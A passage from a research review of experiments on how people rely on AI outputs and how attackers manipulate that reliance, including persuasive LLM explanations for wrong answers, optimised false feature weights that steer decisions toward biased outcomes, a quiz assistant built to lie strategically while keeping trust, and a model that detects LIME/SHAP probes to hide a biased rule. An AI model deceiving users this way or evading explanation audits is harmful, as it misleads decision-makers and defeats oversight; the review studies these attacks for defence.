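The difference was largest when the model was wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw the list gave its wrong top diagnosis 63% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80% when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five named options looks complete, while step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check against the scan.

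This is the strongest evidence here that format matters to professionals, but the researchers generated each format with a different prompt, and the prompts changed the answers as well as their appearance. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the top item. The groups therefore saw errors on different patients, with four wrong cases in the step-by-step group and seven in the list group. Some of those seven may simply have been cases where the wrong answer was tempting.

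When Spitzer's team kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. The researchers argue that this filter removes the cases where the model's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Both points are fair, but settling the question would require an experiment that presents the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

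Too little trust was also a problem. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A display that made these physicians more sceptical might have protected them from some errors but also led them to reject correct answers.

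### The same answers with different support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of presentation in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the US public to check 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers gave the false answers the same format and level of detail as the true ones so that style would not give them away.

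Each group had different material for checking the answers. One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search method. The last group read an explanation written by a language model that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and a reader who looked only at that result might conclude that the choice of support hardly mattered. But with 30% of answers wrong, the published figures for acceptance and accuracy are enough to work out both kinds of error:

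acceptance = 0.3·a + 0.7·(1 − r)

accuracy = 0.3·(1 − a) + 0.7·(1 − r)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives acceptance − accuracy = 0.3·(2a − 1), which gives *a* and then *r*. For the group with explanations, the difference is 86.5% − 80.8% = 5.7 points, so *a* is about 0.60. The values of *a* and *r* in the table are approximations calculated this way.

| What people could check | Answers accepted | Accuracy | a: wrong answers accepted | r: right answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
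|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% | 45.8 |
| Three matching paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% | 25.4 |

Compared with the full article, the explanation more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With the explanation, people also rejected almost no right answers, and the two changes largely offset each other in the overall score.

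Whether the explanation is an improvement therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. If *a* and *r* stayed the same, people with explanations would make fewer mistakes than people with the full article whenever fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, they would make about half as many. A company that tested the two displays on an accurate system would have good reason to choose the explanation. An attacker who could falsify one chosen answer would also prefer it, because it would raise the chance of success from about 26% to about 60%.

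The explanation group could not open the article, so they had little to check the explanation against. They were also told that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so an explanation defending the answer looked like agreement between two systems. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of persuasive wording from the effects of the missing evidence and the apparent agreement. The model also sometimes failed to follow its instructions and explained why a false answer was false. If every explanation had defended its answer, people would probably have accepted even more wrong answers.

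Participants rated all three kinds of support about equally trustworthy, so asking them whether they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the problem. However, people who saw explanations had more trust in the system that produced the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those with the full article.

The harm was also concentrated in the harder items. The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries the explanation group did significantly worse than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues had not planned their main study around this comparison and treat it as exploratory. It is still concerning because many clinical summaries combine several facts from different parts of a record.

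### Length, stated confidence and charts

Explanations can also persuade by their length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. The answers came from the older models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In one experiment, the researchers had the models present their answers in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, stated only how sure the model was of its answer.

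People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that people had rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model.

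The stated confidence also had a strong effect. People rated an answer most likely to be correct when the model wrote that it was sure, less likely when it was somewhat sure, and least likely when it was not sure. The researchers had told the models which phrase to use regardless of their internal probabilities, so the phrase by itself carried no information about the answer. An attacker could change "not sure" to "sure" by deleting one word, without changing the answer.

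Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, and found that people judged more accurately whether these responses were correct. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they had rejected. A warning that an output is doubtful is of limited use to someone with no other way to find the answer, although a physician can often order another test.

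Later work fits the finding about stated confidence better than the idea that every explanation raises trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions using AI advice that came with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. The three groups' average confidence in their own decisions was almost identical, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. High AI certainty raised participants' confidence by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points.

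*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk messages for people seeking health information from language models. Adding a mechanistic explanation did not significantly change how confident people were in deciding whether to rely on the model. Its effect on general trust was just short of significant in the main test and just significant in a second test, so it may have a small effect on trust.

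These null results don't directly contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who asked people how likely the model was to be right. The two later experiments asked people how confident they were in their own decisions. Someone can think an AI answer is more likely to be right without becoming more confident in their own decision.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews research on reliance and concludes that explanations can increase it and expressing uncertainty can reduce it, with effects that vary between people and situations. It also cites evidence that people looking up information are quite sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent and less sensitive to whether they are correct. A false explanation that never contradicts itself would exploit this weakness.

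Charts allow a similar test, because a designer can draw the same data in two ways. Correll and Heer cite a polling experiment that compared a bar chart with a violin plot and found that presentation had an effect even though no number was false. The experiment measured a belief about an election rather than a decision, and a clinician who misjudges the slope of a line may still order the right test because the patient looks ill. The catalogue of 74 chart problems by Lo and colleagues records which faults occur but not how far each one shifts a reader's answer. An informative experiment on a hospital dashboard would show clinicians the same oxygen readings on two different axes and compare the orders they place.

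### From short tasks to professional work

The online experiments are good at isolating a cause. Irons and colleagues could randomly assign the support because their participants had no established way of working and a wrong answer about grouse would hurt nobody. For the same reasons, the size of the effect may be different in professional work. They point out that professional data curators may care more about quality and be less inclined to accept an AI explanation.

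The exclusion rules may also have made people look more careful than they are. The researchers excluded any article that a participant finished in under 30 seconds or without opening more than a little of the supporting material, and they replaced participants who had two or more such articles. This makes sense for comparing kinds of support, but it removes the people who accept an answer without looking, and a hospital can't exclude its most hurried staff in the same way.

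Studies with professionals avoid some of these problems but have others. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students examined images on their own devices rather than under clinical viewing conditions, and could not return to an earlier image until the end of the examination. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected. People who cannot see an image properly have more reason to accept the AI's output, so such a study could overestimate overreliance.

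The mix of cases also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how radiologists respond when cancer is unusually common. Half of the study's mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with a few per thousand in ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of the images may find a false alarm more believable than a radiologist in ordinary screening would.

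Planted errors create a similar difficulty. Dratsch's readers met a wrong suggestion in 30% of the main set, and the group given flawed suggestions in Qazi's study met them in half of their cases. People who notice errors that often may become suspicious within an hour, which would make them look less trusting than they are with a tool that seldom fails. But both imaging studies began with correct examples, ten mammograms for Dratsch's readers and five scans for Kim's. This gave the system a good record just before its errors began, which is roughly what an attacker willing to wait would do in Fan and colleagues' model. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the studies don't show which is larger.

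Written cases also leave out much of the work of a consultation. A physician with a live patient has to decide what to ask while she is still forming an opinion, and an AI suggestion at that stage can affect which facts she collects. The primary care copilot researchers note that most randomised evidence comes from fixed text or structured tasks. Such tasks already include the evidence against a wrong suggestion, whereas a physician who accepts one early in a consultation may never ask the question that would have revealed the error.

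Professional pressures can also lead people to act on AI output they doubt. Two of Kim's nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there. Another said that referring physicians become uneasy when they learn of a positive AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to explain why. A false mark could therefore lead to an unnecessary scan even if the person who orders it is not deceived.

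## Experiments in which someone tries to mislead the decision-maker

Irons and colleagues instructed a language model to justify every answer, true or false. This was close to an attack, but they were studying how people check AI output in general. Other researchers have deliberately acted as attackers, choosing which outputs to falsify, what to write beside them or when to intervene, and then measured how people responded. As in the experiments without an attacker, measuring the effect of the manipulation itself requires a comparison group that gets the same outputs without it.

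### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) followed their earlier simulation with a test on people. In their threat model, the system has already given a wrong answer and the attacker wants the user to believe it. The attacker controls only the explanation and cannot change the question, the options or the answer. He might gain this control by altering the prompt template that a hospital uses for all its explanations, training the model on malicious examples, or intercepting the text on its way to the screen.

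The researchers varied four features of the explanations. Each explanation used one of seven ways of reasoning, such as an analogy or a step-by-step argument, and one of three kinds of evidence: citations and statistics, equations, or nothing from outside the model. The tone was flattering, sympathetic or neutral, and the format was either plain prose or text with visual emphasis, such as tables and bold type. This gave 126 possible framings. The language model Llama 3.3 then wrote each explanation, usually in 75 to 200 words, with instructions to persuade the reader and not to check whether the answer was right. A smaller model rated how convincing each explanation was, and the researchers removed the weakest, as a competent attacker probably would.

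The 205 participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test for language models, on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. The system answered 10 questions correctly with a valid explanation and 30 incorrectly with a persuasive explanation. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each question and chose the main reason for their rating.

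Fan and colleagues measure the attack's success by what they call the *trust miscalibration gap*:

gap = mean trust under adversarial explanations − mean trust under benign explanations

A gap of zero means people trusted the wrong answers as much as the right ones, and a negative gap means they trusted the wrong answers less, as they should. The table shows the gap for each main reason. The bottom row is a weighted average calculated from the published figures and includes the few trials where people gave some other reason.

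| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong-answer trials | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Confidence in the answer itself | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| General trust or distrust of AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All trials | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 |

*When AI Persuades* emphasises that when people said they were judging by the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. It concludes that a persuasive explanation can keep trust high even when the answer is false.

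### How well the trust gap supports that conclusion

The gap in the top row is slightly negative, meaning that these people trusted wrong answers slightly less than right ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .253), which does not prove that trust was equal. But the 95% confidence interval is narrow for a seven-point scale, running from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 points in favour of right ones, so the claim of near-equality holds up fairly well for these trials.

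A more serious problem is that trials were placed in the top row based on a reason people gave after they had read and judged the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer could well tick the option about being confident in the answer "regardless of the explanation", which would take the trial out of that row.

Suppose that 100 people see a wrong answer. Eighty miss the error, rate their trust at 4.6 and cite the explanation as their reason. The other 20 spot the error, rate their trust at 2 and cite their own knowledge. If right answers also average 4.6, the row for people who cited the explanation shows no gap between right and wrong answers, even though average trust in the wrong answer was only 4.08. Sorting people by their reasons can therefore hide successful detection. Across all trials in the experiment, without this sorting, people trusted wrong answers nearly 0.4 points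 less than right ones.

Confidence in the answer did not guarantee protection either. People who gave confidence as their reason still rated wrong answers at 4.47 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. Fan and colleagues call this category "prior knowledge", but some participants presumably believed the wrong answer before they read the explanation.

The study also reports large positive gaps, up to 0.91 points, but these come from the top of a ranking of 126 framings, each with few of the 7,539 ratings. Equations appeared only in the mathematics and logic questions, so the 42 framings that use them share 826 ratings of wrong answers and 162 of right ones, or at most about 20 and 4 per framing on average. Averages of so few ratings vary widely by chance, and five of the top ten framings and all of the bottom ten use equations. Wrong answers in mathematics were easier to spot, which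 helps to explain the bottom of the ranking but not the top.

The two highest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, belong to framings that use citations and statistics. If the researchers spread the other ratings evenly, each of the 84 framings without equations has about 58 ratings of wrong answers and 20 of right ones. Individual ratings typically differed from their average by nearly two points, so the gap for one framing has a standard error of roughly 0.45. Even if all 84 framings were equally persuasive, with a true gap a little below zero, the highest measured gap would typically be about 0.8 by chance alone. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the top framing is more dangerous than the twentieth.

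Comparisons that pool many framings are more reliable. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those without outside evidence. They also generally preferred a neutral tone to flattery or sympathy. An attacker would apparently do better to cite evidence in a neutral tone than to flatter or sympathize with the decision-maker.

Even a large positive trust miscalibration gap would not show that the framing caused the trust, because the benign explanations accompanied right answers and the adversarial ones accompanied wrong answers. To isolate the effect of persuasion, a researcher would have to show the same wrong answer with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one. The design includes a framing with the plainest option in all four respects, but the gap is not measured against it.

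The study's measure of trust is also only indirect evidence of what people would decide. Fan and colleagues define trust as willingness to rely on the system's answer, but their sample survey screen asks people how much they trust the explanation. Someone could reject an answer despite a convincing explanation, or accept it despite a poor one. Participants never chose an answer themselves, so the study can't provide an estimate of *a*, the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

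### Harder questions and trusting users

The results by subject are more worrying for medicine than the overall average suggests.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
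| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Question difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, people rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right answers at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (4.73 against 4.53). This is consistent with people relying on the explanation when they can't check the answer.

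But being unable to check the answers would only bring the gap to zero. A positive gap means that something made the wrong answers look better than the right ones. It may have been persuasive wording. The wrong answers may also have been tempting already, because exam writers choose them to attract people who half know the subject, and a correct medical answer can easily sound less natural than a false one. The study can't separate these causes.

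Participants also had little chance to check anything. The survey warned them when they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who did so more than five times. This kept people from looking up the answers, but it also removed a precaution that a careful professional would take, such as a physician opening the patient's record when an explanation seems doubtful. The researchers suggest their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings, where time pressure and richer displays might make people more vulnerable. That may be right for hurried users, but access to the evidence would make people less vulnerable.

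The study's claim that people with high initial trust in AI are a vulnerable group has a similar weakness. Those who strongly trusted AI at the start rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61, but they rated right answers 5.78. The gap between the two (wrong minus right) was −1.17, the most negative of any trust group, so by the study's own measure they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. They just rated both kinds of answer higher than most people did. Only 185 ratings came from this group, so neither interpretation is secure.

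### Explanations tuned to produce a chosen decision

An attacker who knows how people have used a system's explanations can try to influence a particular decision instead of trust in general. Li and Yin tested this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), using explanations made of feature weights, which show how much each fact counts for or against a recommendation. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani had edited explanations by hand and, according to Li and Yin, showed that changes such as hiding sensitive features could mislead people about whether to trust a model. Li and Yin wanted to automate the editing.

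To build their attack, they first asked 272 people to decide 15 cases each with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation. They then trained a small neural network for each task to predict the person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. In cross-validation, the networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

For each new case, the attacker picks the decision he wants and searches for false weights that would make the network predict it:

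choose e′ to minimise loss(H(x, y, e′), target), subject to sign(Σe′) = sign(y)

Here *x* is the case, *y* is the AI's yes/no recommendation written as +1 or −1, *e′* is the list of false weights, and *H* is the network that predicts what the person will do. The loss is small when the predicted decision matches the target. The condition requires the weights to add up in favour of the recommendation, so that the explanation never openly contradicts it. The attacker leaves the recommendation unchanged and needs no access to the AI model.

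Suppose the system predicts that a defendant will not reoffend, and the attacker wants the reader to decide that he will. In an invented example, the attacker could show weights of −0.50 for age, −0.45 for the current charge and +0.90 for previous offences. The total of −0.05 still barely supports the recommendation, but the reader sees one large reason to reject it. If the system had predicted that the defendant would reoffend, the attacker could make every weight positive. The method can therefore push people towards a recommendation, which could cause overreliance if it is wrong, or away from one, which could cause underreliance if it is right.

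Li and Yin tried the attack on four tasks, with the aim of making people's decisions unfair to particular groups.

| Task | AI accuracy | Decisions the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | Yes for men, no for women |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white defendants |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | Yes for Democratic-leaning text, no for Republican-leaning text |
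| Is this text toxic? | 86% | Yes if it targets white people, no if it targets Black people |

Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the manipulated weights. Others saw unmanipulated weights from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods for estimating how much each feature influenced a model. All the groups received the same AI predictions for the same cases, so only the explanation differed. This makes the comparison much cleaner than the one in *When AI Persuades*.

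The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positive rates and in false negative rates. In a hypothetical case, if participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 25% of the white defendants who did not, the difference in false positive rates would be 15 percentage points.

Manipulated explanations significantly increased the difference in false positives for income and reoffending, and the difference in false negatives for biased text. For toxic text, the effect on false positives fell just short of significance. Across eight comparisons (four tasks with two measures each), chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so three are good evidence that the attack works. But no task showed a significant effect on both measures. Li and Yin give significance levels in the text but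 show effect sizes only in a chart, so it is harder to tell how many decisions the attack changed than whether it changed any.

They conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. After the task, participants rated the explanations for qualities such as transparency, usefulness and agreement with their own reasoning, and the ratings did not differ significantly between manipulated and honest explanations. This is weaker evidence than if participants had looked for tampering and missed it. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so those shown manipulated explanations had no honest ones to compare them with. A person can also find an explanation odd without rating it as less useful. A stronger test would warn people that some explanations might be false and ask them to identify them.

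The researchers also used the same technique to improve decisions. They estimated the right answer with a statistical method that combines human and AI judgements, then altered the weights to push people towards it. Accuracy rose significantly on three tasks but not on the fourth, detecting toxic text, where people were already more than 80% accurate. These helpful explanations were no more faithful to the model than the hostile ones, and people did not rate them differently from honest explanations either. A hospital that judged explanations only by whether they improved decisions could therefore approve false ones.

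The attack gives security teams a reason to protect records that might otherwise look harmless. Each time a nurse replies to a sepsis alert, the system could store the alert, the reasons displayed and the reply. An attacker could use these records to train a model of how staff respond. Li and Yin needed only 630 to 1,200 decisions per task to train theirs, although nurses' decisions may be harder to predict than strangers' guesses about income.

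### Making people distrust a good system

The two attacks above try to make people accept a claim or a decision. Other attackers may want people to stop using the system. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, asked when an attacker with this goal should attack.

Participants identified birds in photographs, choosing from nine types such as sparrows and gulls. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was 96% accurate before any attack. The attacker knew everything about the AI and could make small changes to a photograph that caused it to answer wrongly. The attack targets the model in order to change how people treat its later outputs.

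The attacker also needed to know which photographs people found easy. Lu and colleagues had 179 other people identify birds without AI. If most of them agreed on which bird a photograph showed, the researchers assumed that people would be confident about it. They trained a second model to predict this for new photographs, and it was right 87% of the time.

In the first phase of the main experiment, each of 225 participants worked through 16 photographs, and the attacker made the AI wrong on five. For some participants the researchers chose the five at random, and for others they chose those that people were most likely to be sure about. They also varied whether the false answer was a random bird or one that the software rated as especially unlike the real bird. In the second phase, everyone saw the same ten photographs, without attacks. The AI was right on all ten, so any refusal to follow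 it was underreliance.

People whose AI had failed on easy photographs agreed with it less often in the second phase (p = .031). How absurd the false answer was made no significant difference. Failures on easy photographs probably reduced agreement because people test a system on questions they can answer themselves. Participants know the AI is wrong when it calls an obvious gull a sparrow, but if it misidentifies a bird they don't recognise, they may not notice the error and may trust the AI as much as before.

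The effect was small. Timing explained about 2% of the variation between participants in how often they agreed with the AI, and the difference in reported trust was marginal (p = .07). How often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing, the most direct measure of its influence, did not differ significantly. Agreement includes cases where the person would have chosen the same bird anyway, so the lack of a clear effect on switching weakens the result. But people can switch only when they start with a different answer, which leaves fewer cases to measure.

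All four groups faced five attacks, so the experiment can compare attacks at two different times, but it cannot show how much trust an attack destroys compared with no attack.

Lu and colleagues went on to design an attacker that decides, case by case, whether an attack is worth the risk of exposure. It infers the user's hidden level of trust from the answers they accept and reject, predicts how an attack would change it, and looks up to two cases ahead. In their tests its payoff was:

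payoff = 0.5 × rejected recommendations − cost × number of attacks

At a cost of 0.3, an attack is worthwhile only if it leads to more than 0.6 extra rejections on average. The method did better than attacking always, never, at random or only on easy cases, especially when the cost was moderate. But it was tested only on simulated users. In the main test, those users followed the same kind of mathematical model that the attacker used to predict them, an advantage it might not have against real people. The method also beat the alternatives in a test with two differently designed types of simulated user.

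The timing result may explain an apparent conflict between Lu and colleagues, who found effects that lasted into a new set of tasks, and *When AI Persuades*, where a wrong answer on one question changed trust in the next by only 0.01 points. Most participants in *When AI Persuades* judged by the explanation and hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, so they had little reason to distrust the next answer. The bird experiment deliberately placed errors where people could recognise them. This suggests that an attacker who wants to discredit a sepsis tool would do better to trigger alerts for patients who are obviously well than for borderline cases, where the nurse might think the software had detected something she had missed.

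### A hostile assistant in a team

Each lie that people discover makes an attacker's next lie less effective. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built a quiz assistant designed to balance misleading people now against keeping their trust for later lies.

Seventy-five university students, in 25 teams of three, played in person for 25 rounds. In each round, the team chose a difficulty level and each member answered a trivia question alone. The members then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For example, a team that put 30% of its points on the AI and 40% on its best player could earn at most 30% of the possible score if both were wrong. Everyone learned the correct answer at the end of the round.

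For the first ten rounds, the AI gave honest answers and was 75% accurate. For the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It had access to the correct answer, each player's answer and how often each player had been right. When it lied in a round where the most accurate player so far was wrong, it gave that player's answer, which the team had most reason to believe.

To decide when to lie, the assistant had to predict how the team would share out its points. Musaffar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One came from psychological research and treats trust as a running record of successes and failures. Before the shares are adjusted to add up to one, average trust in a teammate is:

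trust = (1 + w_s × successes) / (2 + w_s × successes + w_f × failures)

The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. With both at 1, a teammate with eight successes and two failures earns trust of 9/12, or 0.75. Raising w_f to 3 lowers trust to 9/16, or 0.56. The other method was a neural network that learned from the teams' behaviour, with a memory of the last five rounds.

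The assistant with the neural network significantly lowered the average score compared with the first ten rounds (p < .01). The assistant with the psychological model also lowered it, but not significantly (p = .12). Under the neural network's attack, teams came to distrust the AI and gave fewer and fewer points to its answers. By then, the AI had already made them lose points, and they did not learn to shift points towards their best player or away from their worst.

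The comparison with the first ten rounds has two weaknesses. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a different choice of questions could account for some of the decline. Also, no group had an AI that made the same number of mistakes at random, and more frequent mistakes will lower the score even without a strategy. The difference between the two attackers is better evidence that strategy mattered, because both groups played equally long and the neural network did significantly more damage (p < .05). But with 12 teams in one group and 13 in the other, a few unusual teams could affect the result.

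The researchers also gave four language models the players' records, answers and discussions from the same games and had them divide the points. All four scored significantly worse in the attacked rounds. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game but lost more under attack than the models that do not reason step by step. Since the models lost points without having human psychology, part of the damage probably came from the situation, because it is reasonable to back a usually reliable player and a usually reliable AI when they agree, even if their answer turns out to be wrong.

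Musaffar and colleagues doubt that the attack would work well in practice, because it depends on prompt and accurate information about who was right. A trivia game provides this information after every round, but a hospital often doesn't, which would make the attack harder to plan. However, staff need the same information to discover that the assistant is lying, so slow feedback could make attacks harder to detect as well as less precise.

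### Overreliance and underreliance under attack

The four studies differ in which error the attacker wants to cause and in how close their measurements come to that error.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Intended error | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | The explanation | Overreliance | Self-reported trust | Trust nearly equal when people judged by the explanation, but lower for wrong answers overall |
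| Li and Yin | The feature weights | Either, depending on the case | Decisions, as differences in error rates between groups | Significantly less fair decisions on three of four tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | The AI's answers, through altered images | Underreliance | Later agreement with correct advice | Less agreement after errors on easy cases |
| Musaffar and colleagues | The assistant's answers | Overreliance | Team scores and influence points | Lower scores, followed by distrust |

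Li and Yin provide the most direct evidence on interface attacks, because the attacker in their study changed only the explanation and the researchers recorded decisions. The studies by Lu and colleagues and by Musaffar and colleagues show how people react to false outputs. Their results would apply to interface attacks only if a false output looks the same whether an intruder changes it in the model or on the screen, which is a reasonable assumption because the user sees only the screen.

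None of the studies provides values of *a* and *r* before and after an attack for the earlier formula. The nearest estimate is still the higher *a* that Irons and colleagues found with AI explanations, but the people who saw those explanations could not open the article. An attacker who controls only the explanation usually cannot block access to the evidence, so he may raise *a* by less.

An attacker also can't easily cause overreliance and underreliance at once. To cause overreliance, he would target cases the user can't judge independently and keep the system accurate the rest of the time. To cause underreliance, he would make the system fail obviously, but each such failure makes users less likely to believe a later false output. A hospital watching for a sudden loss of trust could therefore detect an attempt to discredit its tool but miss a careful attempt to exploit users' trust in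 it.

### Experts at work

All four studies tested members of the public or students on tasks that were not their jobs. In *When AI Persuades*, only seven of the 205 participants had a doctoral or professional degree. Li and Yin had online workers predict whether defendants would reoffend, and no judges or probation officers took part. Earlier work involved people with more expertise. Fan and colleagues describe Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations as capable of misleading experts, and the 2021 study of manipulated medical images tested human readers, though in that study the image itself was altered, not what a system displayed beside it.

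Expertise could affect the two errors differently. *When AI Persuades* found that people who were confident in the answer distinguished right from wrong much better than those who judged by the explanation, so experts may be harder to persuade, although Dratsch's mammogram study showed that experience does not rule out overreliance. But the bird experiment suggests that confidence also makes an obvious error more damaging. A specialist recognises more errors than a beginner, and an attacker could use that to discourage her from relying on a system that is usually right. Nobody has tested this prediction with an attacker and a group of specialists.

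A physician who doubts an output can also repeat a test or call a colleague, which would probably reduce *a* for decisions she has time to check. These options would help less for a nurse who must respond to an alert in seconds. The experiments do not cover either situation.

Frequent errors may have made participants in these experiments suspicious, as in the studies with planted errors. Three-quarters of the answers in *When AI Persuades* were wrong, the bird classifier failed on at least five of the first 16 photographs, and the quiz assistant was hostile for 15 rounds in a row. Someone who wanted to harm one patient might falsify a single output after the tool had worked well for a year, and staff would have seen no earlier falsified output to make them suspicious.

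## Technical demonstrations of falsified explanations, citations and displays

Li and Yin could show people false feature weights because they ran the experiment. An outside attacker first has to get a false explanation, citation or reading onto someone else's screen. Computer scientists have shown several ways to do this, and their papers are good evidence of what an attacker can falsify and with what access. However, most of these researchers measured only the output, and their experiments seldom involved people who had to make a decision.

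### How a model can hide its reasons from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, which produced the honest weights in Li and Yin's experiment, explain a decision without looking inside the model. They run altered copies of the case through the model and record how its output changes.

To explain why a bank's model refused a loan, LIME adds random noise to the applicant's details to create many similar records. The model decides on each one. LIME then fits a simple formula, with one weight per feature, that reproduces these decisions as closely as possible:

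choose g to minimise Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + complexity of g

Here *f* is the bank's model, *g* is the simple formula, *x′* is an altered copy, and π(x′) gives more influence to copies that resemble the applicant. The weights in *g* are the explanation. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's details with typical values from other records instead of adding noise. Its weights must also add up to the difference between this applicant's result and the average result. By default, LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation and SHAP makes 500, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

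Many of these copies look unlike any real person. A 22-year-old applicant might acquire 30 years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to build a model that behaves differently when an explanation method is running. It has a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector that tells real records from altered copies:

output = biased rule if the record looks real; harmless rule if it looks like an altered copy

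Suppose the biased rule refuses every woman and approves every man, while the harmless rule refuses anyone whose repayments would take a high share of income. A woman with high repayments applies. SHAP makes copies of her record and replaces some details in each with those from a typical record, in this case that of a man with low repayments. The copies also differ from her record in details that neither rule uses, and the detector uses these differences to identify them.

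| Record | Biased model, no disguise | Biased model, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Real applicant: woman, high repayments | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy: man, high repayments | Approve | Refuse |
| Copy: woman, low repayments | Refuse | Approve |
| Copy: man, low repayments | Approve | Approve |

Without the disguise, only a change of sex reverses the decision, so SHAP puts all the weight on sex. The disguise makes a change in repayments the only one that reverses it, so SHAP shifts all the weight to repayments. The real applicant is refused either way, but a loan officer who checked the second explanation would read that the applicant's repayments were too high.

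Slack and colleagues tested a similar model on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The disguise shifted the main weight away from gender in 91% of LIME's explanations and 85% of SHAP's. On two crime datasets, where the biased rule used race, it shifted the main weight away from race in all of LIME's explanations. It did the same in 84% of SHAP's explanations on one dataset and 100% on the other, but these rates fell to 67% and 71% when the harmless rule combined two features.

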